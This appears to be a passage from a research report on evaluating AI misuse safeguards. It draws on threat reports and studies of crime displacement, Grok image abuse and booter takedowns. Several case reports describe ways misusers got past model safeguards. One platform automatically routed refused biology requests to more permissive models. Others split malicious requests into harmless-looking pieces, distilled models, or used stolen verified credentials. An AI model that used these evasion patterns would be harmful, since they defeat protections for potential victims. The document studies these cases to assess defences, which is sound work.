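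They also grouped measures into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Excess risk rose by 1.00 standard deviation after a wave of early laws and platform bans in January 2020, and by 1.12 after a wave of standards and proposals in January 2022. Both increases were significant. The waves of October 2023 and March 2024 had no clear effect.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the pattern to where each measure acts. A platform can remove deepfakes from its own service, whereas an international declaration can't reach anonymous people who have already downloaded the tools. This explanation is plausible and would matter to anyone choosing a safeguard. It also fits the Cruise suspension, since one company controlled all the cars.

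The evidence for it is thin, however. Around the time of TikTok's update, the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window would usually contain one incident or none. If incidents arrived at random at a steady rate of 0.25 a month, any given window would have a 47 percent chance of containing none. About one in four pairs of neighbouring windows would have at least one incident in the first and none in the second, even without a new policy. The significance test does little to rule out such a chance drop, because it compares only three monthly values with three others, and a run of months without incidents can look like a very precise measurement of low risk.

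TikTok's update may also have come too late to explain the fall. In a more detailed breakdown of the same series, Abraham and colleagues date the start of a low period to July 2020, a month before the update, and attribute that period to the COVID-19 pandemic.

Another result from the same analysis makes it hard to conclude that TikTok's update caused the fall in excess risk. In December 2019 Facebook launched a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, and excess risk then rose by 1.77 standard deviations (p = 0.006), almost exactly as much as it fell after TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues suggest that people may have been looking harder for deepfakes. If so, the fall after TikTok's update could likewise have come from people looking less.

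The increases that followed broader measures may reflect simultaneity bias, since governments tend to act when a problem is already growing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an existing trend could explain the increases after the first two waves. The second wave came two months before the break they identified in March 2022, so its six-month window would have included the rise whatever effect the new standards had.

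Some of the broad measures also had little chance to work within three months. The AI Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, six months after the Act came into force and three months after the comparison ended. The lack of a fall in late 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of how well the Act works once regulators can enforce it.

The same method performed no better for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues examined 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company suspensions, and found no significant effects. They expected eight of the events to reduce incidents, but incidents rose after four of those and fell after three. The method couldn't detect the effect of suspending Cruise's whole fleet, so it is unlikely to detect the effect of a content policy.

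### Poor records and changed behaviour

An analyst can distinguish measurement failures from the kind Lucas described by asking whether a complete record of every attempt and every harm would have prevented them. Such a record would have shown the benefit of the Cruise suspension, and with it, Atherton's search through the Kosovan press would not have changed the trend. But the developer still would not have known how many fraudsters would switch models in response to its first identity check.

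The break in the deepfake series does not clearly belong to either group. Better tools could have increased misuse without any change in policy, and wider publicity could have increased the share of misuse recorded in the database. As with the oil shocks and the Phillips curve, a sudden break is not by itself evidence for the Lucas critique.

One safeguard can cause both failures. In the earlier choice model, 400 frauds a month succeeded before the identity check, and all of them used the developer's model. Suppose the developer's investigators uncover some of these frauds, so that 10 percent reach a public database, which shows 40 incidents a month. The straight line predicts that successful frauds will fall to 140, so the analyst expects 14 records at the same 10 percent rate.

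After the check begins, everyone who still commits fraud uses the open-weight model, and 240 frauds succeed, 100 more than the line predicted. No developer is watching these users, so perhaps only 2.5 percent of their frauds reach the database, which shows 6 incidents. The check therefore seems to have worked better than forecast. Better reporting on open-weight models would have revealed the forecast's error, but only afterwards.

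## Case reports: how misusers respond to safeguards

Incident databases rarely record what a misuser did after a refusal or a ban. AI companies can sometimes find out, because they keep logs of what people ask their models and recognise some who return. Several companies now publish threat reports on operations they have shut down. The Lucas critique matters in practice only if misusers change what they do when safeguards change, and these reports contain the most direct evidence that some of them do. The reports are much weaker evidence of how common each response is, because investigators choose which cases to describe.

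### A year of banned accounts

The largest collection covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the activity on each account to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the collection probably has too few people whom Anthropic caught early or who did very little.

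Most of these people were preparing attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67.3 percent) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Between the first and second six months, phishing fell by 8.6 percent and the development of attack tools by 12 percent. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9 percent, and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), describes this as a shift from breaking into systems to working inside them.

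Guru and colleagues call the movement subtle, and the most common techniques hardly changed. They don't say whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points, which matters a lot for a rare technique. If 5 percent of accounts used a technique at first, a relative rise of 8.9 percent would bring the share to about 5.4 percent, while a rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to 13.9 percent.

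Risk scores changed much more. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 percent.

More capable models could explain both changes. People who want to steal data will ask for more help once the help is good enough to use, whatever the developer's policy. The risk score could also rise because the model contributes more, even if people's requests stay the same.

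Safeguards could have had a similar effect. If Anthropic's filters had got better at catching phishing requests, some phishers would have left for other models, and phishing would have made up less of the remaining activity. That would be the kind of response the critique describes. But the study doesn't compare the dates of new safeguards with the dates of the activity. Anthropic also used the findings to design some of its newer safeguards, and those can't have caused the changes because they came later.

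Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. Suppose the mix of misusers stayed the same all year. For detection to explain the whole rise, a higher-risk account's chance of entering the study, relative to a lower-risk account's, would have had to grow to about 2.5 times its earlier level. That seems a lot for six months. But even a 50 percent increase in the relative chance would have raised the share of higher-risk accounts to 43 percent, explaining about two fifths of the rise.

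Capability is probably the simplest explanation for the shift to work inside networks, but these data can't rule out the other two. To do that, an analyst would need to know when each filter changed and which requests it refused.

### Why the most capable models have so few cases

Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, an attempt at illicit copying, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The rest involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases for each model, but invented numbers can show what result a simple fit to this pattern would give.

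Suppose models with capability scores of 2, 3 and 4 have 8, 10 and 12 cases, and the best-protected model scores 5 and has one case. A line fitted to the first three models rises by 2 cases for each point of capability, but a line fitted to all four falls by 1.9. An analyst who took the second line as causal would conclude that making models more capable reduces misuse, and would forecast about 3 cases for a model that scores 6, whether or not it had safeguards.

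Stronger safeguards are one rival explanation, and Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable supports it. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills to train its own models. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards made the attempt less and less useful and that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In another case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all the planning on two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

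In both cases the safeguard moved misuse from a protected model to a less protected one, so the second model is a poor comparison. Each incident that moves from Fable to Opus widens the gap between their counts by two, even though the total stays the same.

Restricted access could also explain the pattern. The general public can't use the Mythos models, so few people have had the chance to misuse them, though others may still want to. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about thirty AI companies in around four days. Every route to the model failed, so a count of successful misuse would not include these attempts to reach it.

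Timing is a third possible explanation. Fable 5 came out in 2026, after the period began, and investigators need time to uncover an operation. Some misuse of Fable may also have gone unnoticed or been too ordinary for a report about notable cases.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If safeguards kept the count low, it would rise when the developer weakened them. If restricted access kept it low, it would rise when more people could use the models. If the models were too new, it will rise anyway. The Zhipu case is some evidence that safeguards mattered, but it depends on Anthropic's reading of the employees' motives, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its safeguards look effective. It is also a single case, and an AI company's employees can probably compare models more easily than an ordinary fraudster can.

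### Switching models

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is not available. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator was back within days.

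The platform's developer had already built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After the bans, the developer changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if the sensitive ones reached Claude.

In the earlier choice model, each person picked one AI model for everything, but in this case software picked a model for each request. The platform's customers could keep using Claude for ordinary work, so the number of accounts and overall activity might hardly change, while the requests that Claude would have refused disappeared from Anthropic's records.

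Misuse can also continue after a model refuses to help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of that month, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts and hashtags online that matched the report, and concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

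The person also described running open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if true, the refusal may not have caused the group to switch models, because it had hundreds of staff and may have been using those models already. It is also hard to say whether the refusal made the campaign less effective. The posts that OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, but so did many posts from other influence operations that had AI help.

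Some misusers use several models at once, which makes it harder to tell whether they have switched. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. The operator may have moved to Claude after trouble at OpenAI, or may have used both all along.

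OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract its models' reasoning. Zhipu's campaigns against Anthropic took place around the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that one company's safeguards led Zhipu to target the other.

Some misusers stay with a product even when they have an alternative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres and technology policy. They had to hide their location to use ChatGPT, although capable Chinese open-weight models were freely available. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose ChatGPT. They may have wanted better English or been used to the product. A forecast that everyone with access to an open-weight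 model would switch to one would have been wrong about these two groups.

### How fast misusers adapt

An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia gives some idea of how quickly an attacker could respond to a new defence. Security companies normally study malware, then update their products to recognise it, which forces the attackers to build a new version. This group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its tools. When a product detected one, the agents modified and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mostly to improve the workflow.

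The group was responding to antivirus and similar products, so the case doesn't show that it could get round Anthropic's own safeguards as easily. The case is good evidence that someone has automated the response. It is only weak evidence of the response's speed, because Anthropic gives no figures for how long a rebuild took and says only that such attackers could "at least in theory" respond faster than defenders can produce new detections.

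Other cases show roughly how quickly misusers responded, or at least the order of events. The biology platform returned within days of a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another AI developer first ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different approach, to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Claude's protections stopped the vast majority. The developer then ran a larger campaign using the approaches that had worked.

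That trial shows why an early success rate can be misleading. A filter might stop 99 percent of the approaches an attacker tries, but it will stop far fewer requests once the attacker repeats only the 1 percent that got through. A filter's effect also depends on how quickly misusers adapt. If they need three days to get round each new version and the developer retrains the filter once a month, it works as designed for about a tenth of the time. A developer that tested it only during those three days would badly overestimate its effect over the month.

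Frequent updating kept Lucas's forecasters accurate for a few quarters, but forecasts of misuse may stay accurate for much less time, at least with well-organised groups.

### Getting past an identity check

Anthropic already asks some users to prove their identity. An account can trigger this check if it shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country where Claude isn't available, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. It doesn't report how many people passed, failed or went elsewhere, so the developer in the example can't yet get the numbers it needs from these checks.

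The cases show some ways to get around an identity check. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month, entirely on access credentials stolen from paying customers. An identity check on those accounts would have confirmed the customers' identities and let the hacker continue. The criminal who was looking for an unreleased Claude model also collected verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, partly by taking over sessions in which victims had completed a genuine check. Misusers can also buy access through resellers, whose customers never need their own accounts.

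None of these people was responding to a new identity check by an AI company, so the cases show that such responses are possible but not how common they would be. They also suggest a flaw in the choice model, which assumed that everyone faces the same difficulty, e, in getting past the safeguards. An identity check may be only a minor nuisance to a group that already steals credentials, while a lone fraudster might give up. The check would then stop many small misusers but not the most capable ones, so the number of incidents could fall much more than the harm.

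### People who leave the records

Threat reports are most likely to describe people who came back after a refusal, because someone who gives up rarely makes a notable case. A reader could easily conclude that nearly all misusers adapt. An invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Before a new safeguard, 100 people misuse a developer's model and half of them succeed. Afterwards, 20 remain and still succeed half the time, while anyone who moves to another model succeeds 30 percent of the time. Total successes fall from 50 to 34 if the other 80 people all move, but to 10 if they all give up.

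| | Most people give up | Everyone else moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the developer's model | 20 | 20 |
| Move to another model | 20 | 80 |
| Give up | 60 | 0 |
| Successes with the developer's model | 10 | 10 |
| Successes with another model | 6 | 24 |
| Successes prevented, out of 50 | 34 | 16 |

The developer sees the same 20 people in both columns and could publish the same case studies about them, even though the safeguard prevents more than twice as many successes in the first column as in the second. More detail about those 20 wouldn't help the developer tell the columns apart, because they differ only in the other 80 people.

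Companies could at least publish better figures for their own platforms. Anthropic gives a few. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but did less well when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because this kind of search covers a defined population and period, repeating it before and after a new safeguard would show how many such efforts remained on Claude. It would still miss anyone who hid their link to the institution, and tracing those who left would require records from other companies and from people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

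## Before-and-after studies of protective measures

Some researchers have tried to find out where people go when a protective measure drives them away. They counted harmful behaviour for months before and after the measure, either on several services at once or where it reached the victims.

Before-and-after studies also rely on a forecast, because the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the measure. Most do this by extending an earlier trend or by tracking something similar that the measure didn't affect. Researchers also have to count incidents in the places where the behaviour could have moved. If attacks on a site fall by 100 a week and attacks on its rivals rise by 30 as a result, the measure has prevented only 70 a week. Criminologists call the other 30 *displacement*, which can be a shift to another tool, target, method or time.

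### Grok's image limits

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to edit a photograph. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. It estimates that at least 41 percent of the later images sexualised women.

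X then limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would stop showing real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares samples from before and after the paywall. Of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. Among images from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 percent. Grok was also producing fewer images overall, so the number of such images fell more than the share did.

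The fall is hard to attribute to one measure. AI Forensics finished its second sample on the day of X's announcement, so either X had already tightened the filter or the paywall had changed who was requesting images. Paying users made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. This change alone would explain the fall only if fewer than 10 percent of paying users' earlier images had shown minimal clothing, compared with over 65 percent of everyone else's. Such a large gap seems unlikely, so a tighter filter probably caused much of the fall.

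A trend forecast would have been useless here, because the count had risen 14-fold in nine days and another rise like that would have meant 62 million images in the next nine days. Assuming a steady 4.4 million would have been hardly better, since a craze that took off with one post might have faded within weeks anyway. A count of requests, including those Grok refused, would help show whether people had lost interest or the filter was stopping them.

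Some of the misuse changed form. Conger and colleagues found that after the new restrictions Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. In about 3 percent of them, a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Of these cases, 5.2 percent involved a change into swimwear, while 60.4 percent made the person's clothing more revealing. A filter that mainly caught bikinis would probably produce this pattern, but without the same breakdown for December, the figures don't show that users changed their requests to get round it.

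The 53, 10 and 3 percent figures can't be read as a steady decline because the studies counted different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted only successful requests to sexualise someone, so their figure would probably have been lower than AI Forensics' even in December.

Users also had an easy alternative, because the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit images there than on X. But it did not count the images made there before and after the change, so its evidence does not show how many people moved there.

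Displacement to other companies' sites would have been easier to detect. Fortune (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh from before the limits, in which Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour and the five other leading sites averaged 79. If 5 percent of Grok's output had moved to those five sites, they would have gained 335 images an hour between them. That would have raised their output by about 85 percent even if the 79 was an average for each site rather than for all five combined. Repeating the count in late January could therefore have revealed even slight displacement to these sites.

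### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treat the two events as one intervention and measure what happened on the forum 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

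Their method, *synthetic control*, uses other sections of the same site to forecast posts in the deepfake section. Suppose the average of two ordinary pornography sections had closely matched the deepfake section's weekly posts until April. The same average after April then estimates how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the intervention. To check whether a gap between actual and estimated posts could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the intervention had been aimed at it, and ranked the results.

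| Section | Posts per week compared with forecast | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Because the test ranked only ten sections, the p-value for the 4chan result could not have been below 0.1, however large the increase. Most of the posts there do concern deepfakes, since 86.1 percent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. The "fakes" and "celebrities" sections of Website B showed no significant change, though users may have started to tag their posts differently.

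The intervention clearly didn't stop people from posting deepfakes on these sites, but the extra posts may not have come from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but most of the increase probably came from elsewhere. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have helped deepfake sections grow faster than the ordinary sections in the forecast. The method would count that growth as an effect of the law and the closure.

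The timing raises a similar doubt. Posts on Website A began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and close to a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Users may have been responding to laws they expected, as Lucas would have predicted, but better tools could also explain the early rise.

The material itself can also move quickly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users copied these models to another site, Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Part of the aim was to build an archive, so the number of copies doesn't show how many people kept using the models.

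### Police action against denial-of-service sites

A *booter* is a website that, for a few dollars, floods a computer of the customer's choice with traffic until it goes offline. Many of the customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent out of a game. Researchers count the attacks with decoy machines, which attackers mistake for computers that will amplify their traffic. The decoys can record an attack whichever booter sold it, so they usually still count attacks by customers who switch booters, which makes the data unusually good for measuring displacement.

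Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, fitted a model to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of police action

Attacks had been growing by about 1 percent a week, or 68 percent a year. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. For the next ten weeks, there were an estimated 32 percent fewer attacks than an analyst would have predicted by extending the earlier trend and seasonal pattern (the estimated effect was −0.393, and e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

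When the hacking forum HackForums closed its booter (DDoS-for-hire) marketplace in 2016, attacks were 30 percent below the forecast for the next 13 weeks. Taking down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, reduced attacks by 21 percent, but only for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led that operation, more than doubled, probably in revenge.

The model's significance tests make the drops look more significant than they are, because Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks were well below the model's predictions and then matched them to events in the news. Such a search tends to find large drops, and there is often some police action around the same time. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found a temporary fall after the 2018 seizures, using separate data from an internet exchange and two internet providers. This fall was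 smaller, possibly because the paper did not adjust for the season.

From March 2019, the attack totals that booters published grew again, while the number of attacks reaching the decoys stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues think booters were turning to networks of hacked computers, which send traffic directly to the victim and so bypass the decoys. An analyst who relied only on the decoys would have overestimated how long the police action worked.

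In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used four sources of data to study a larger operation. Police seized 49 domains in December 2022, taking about half of all working booters offline, and another 13 in May 2023. The table converts the estimated effects into percentages and includes Christmas 2021, when no such operation took place. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

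| Source of attack counts | Christmas 2021, no seizures | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −37%* | −39%* | +27% |
| AmpPot decoys | +24% | −43%* | −33% |
| Netscout, a network security company (amplified attacks) | −18%* | −16%* | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | −9% | −13%* | 0% |

All four sources show a significant fall after the December 2022 seizures. But two of them show an almost equal fall the previous Christmas, so some of the apparent effect may be seasonal. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The fall after the seizures lasted at most about six weeks.

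Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new domains received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. Total attacks were nevertheless back to normal by February, so judging the operation by visits to those sites would have greatly overstated its success. Attacks from new booters or by different methods must have made up the difference, which is the kind of displacement the choice model predicted for the identity check.

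All 11 booters seized in May returned. The least committed operators had probably already left, and those who remained had practice. Among nine booters that police seized both times, the median time between registering a new domain and coming back online was one hour, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned in December. A forecast for May based on December's results would have been too optimistic. But the May operation was also much smaller, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

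### Hijackers and opioid users

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of several types of terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988, modelling them together to allow for a fall in one type accompanying a rise in another. Hijackings fell after screening began, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. A forecast based only on past hijackings would have missed both changes.

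Collier and colleagues cite a later study by Laura Dugan and others, which examined hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement reduced them, but tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. Because the study counted only hijackings, it can support the claim that detectors protected aircraft, but not that they reduced terrorism overall.

In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced its tablets with ones that were harder to crush for snorting or injecting. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared American states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose more in the states with more misuse, and the researchers attribute a substantial share of the national increase to the new tablets. Comparing states is better than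 extending a national trend, since cheaper heroin might have increased deaths everywhere. The comparison still assumes that heroin did not spread faster in the high-misuse states for some other reason.

### When displacement is partial or absent

Protective measures can reduce crime without moving it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and street lighting. Of 574 observations, 26 percent showed displacement. Another 27 percent showed the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also fell at places or targets that the measure did not protect. Where crime did move to other places, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected site.

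When the booter Webstresser went offline, several smaller booters also disappeared, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. Of the 48 booters seized in 2022, 23 never returned, and a large site that had listed working booters shut down even though it had not been seized.

Warnings may sometimes reduce attacks even when the services that sell them stay online. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared the growth of attacks on British and American targets, using an index that set both countries to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American one rose to 6.8. Extrapolating the earlier British trend would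 have predicted continued growth.

Users switching to other booters can't explain this result, because the decoys would still have recorded their attacks. The British trend also stayed flat until August, after the adverts had ended. But a British court sentenced a man for booter offences in the same week of December that the campaign began, and police were warning British users of Webstresser in 2018. The adverts may therefore explain only part of the result.

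When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, one large service, vDOS, had to rely on Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite a study of its customer records in which only 11 percent of those who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. This fairly small inconvenience lost vDOS most of these customers, but the records can't show how many of them gave up and how many moved to another booter.

### How far the conditions apply to AI

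Displacement was greatest where people had a close substitute, could switch to it easily and badly wanted the result. Heroin has much the same effect as OxyContin, and a person who is dependent on opioids finds it hard to wait. Burglars who find better locks on one street may not know the next street as well, and may decide not to bother trying elsewhere that evening.

In AI, the availability of close substitutes depends on the task. Almost any recent model can write a convincing phishing email, so a safeguard on one model will probably move much of that work to others. By contrast, the image generator DALL-E 2 was well ahead of earlier tools when OpenAI released it in April 2022. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, with filters and registration. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds no evidence that anyone managed to use it at scale for sexual images of particular people. This is consistent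 with the idea that a safeguard works better when people have no comparable tool to switch to, although it is not a before-and-after comparison.

A substitute can be as capable as the original tool and still lack something misusers want. On X, Grok posted its images publicly under the victim's own post. Someone who wanted to humiliate a woman in public would lose that convenience by moving to a private app, though they could still upload the images themselves.

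Switching is often easier online than on the street. Vu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also visited at least one other, so many users already knew of alternatives. Moving from one company's AI model to another's can take a few minutes, and the biology platform described earlier did it automatically. Running a large open-weight model takes more skill and equipment. The developer should therefore expect more displacement from its identity check if rival companies offer similar models without one than if they all introduce checks together. The low rates of displacement in the crime-prevention review come mostly from physical places, and the rates for AI are probably higher.

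Motives vary more among AI misusers than among people dependent on opioids. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. Of those users, 669 appeared only once and accounted for 44 percent of the cases, while the nine most active accounted for 20 percent. If a safeguard deterred everyone who appeared once and nobody else, it would remove four fifths of the users but less than half of the cases. The sample covers only some of the conversations on X, so a few of the 669 may also have been regular users.

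Deterring only casual users may still be worthwhile. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post about the study by Vu and colleagues, argues that it would be a win if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers. This seems right for image abuse, because deterring hundreds of casual requests could spare many people real distress. Deterring casual users would matter less for attacks on computer networks, because a few capable groups could do most of the harm and an identity check may not stop them.

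The same measure can have different effects even on two illegal online markets. Collier and colleagues found that booter attacks sometimes fell for a few weeks after a well-publicised sentence. They cite research by Isak Ladegaard in which similar publicity seemed to increase revenue on online drug markets. A developer can use the booter studies to decide which responses to look for, but has little reason to expect the same 32 percent fall or ten-week duration from its own identity check.

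## Controlled experiments on safeguards and uplift

An experiment has a comparison group to show what would have happened without a safeguard, so researchers don't need to forecast it. If a developer randomly selects half of its users for a stricter filter, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including how many fraudsters they contain.

In the two-equation example, the regression gave the wrong answer because the developer tightened safeguards whenever fraud rose. A coin toss doesn't depend on fraud, so it works as an instrument, like the storms at the Fulton fish market, and the developer knows that nothing about the users affected the result. Comparing the groups would therefore give the right answer, apart from chance variation, even if the developer didn't know why fraud rises and falls.

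A hacking contest shows why uplift is hard to measure without random assignment. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents tried at least one challenge. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. But teams apparently chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up a hacking agent may already have been better hackers.

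Most of the recent trials randomise who gets access to an AI model, not which safeguards apply. They measure *uplift*, the increase in a misuser's chance of success, speed or scale from AI help. Uplift limits what a safeguard can achieve against a single attempt at misuse, because if the model would not have raised a person's chance of success, refusing to help does not make the attempt less likely to succeed.

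### Active Site's wet-lab trial

The largest such trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group, then worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

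Together, the five tasks imitated building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants first had to show they could measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and the last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

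| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Active Site had planned for higher success rates, of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, and Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters also expected too many successes. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36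 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The statistically significant result for growing cells is weaker than it looks. It excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the groups compared are no longer exactly those formed by random assignment. It is also one of several comparisons, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

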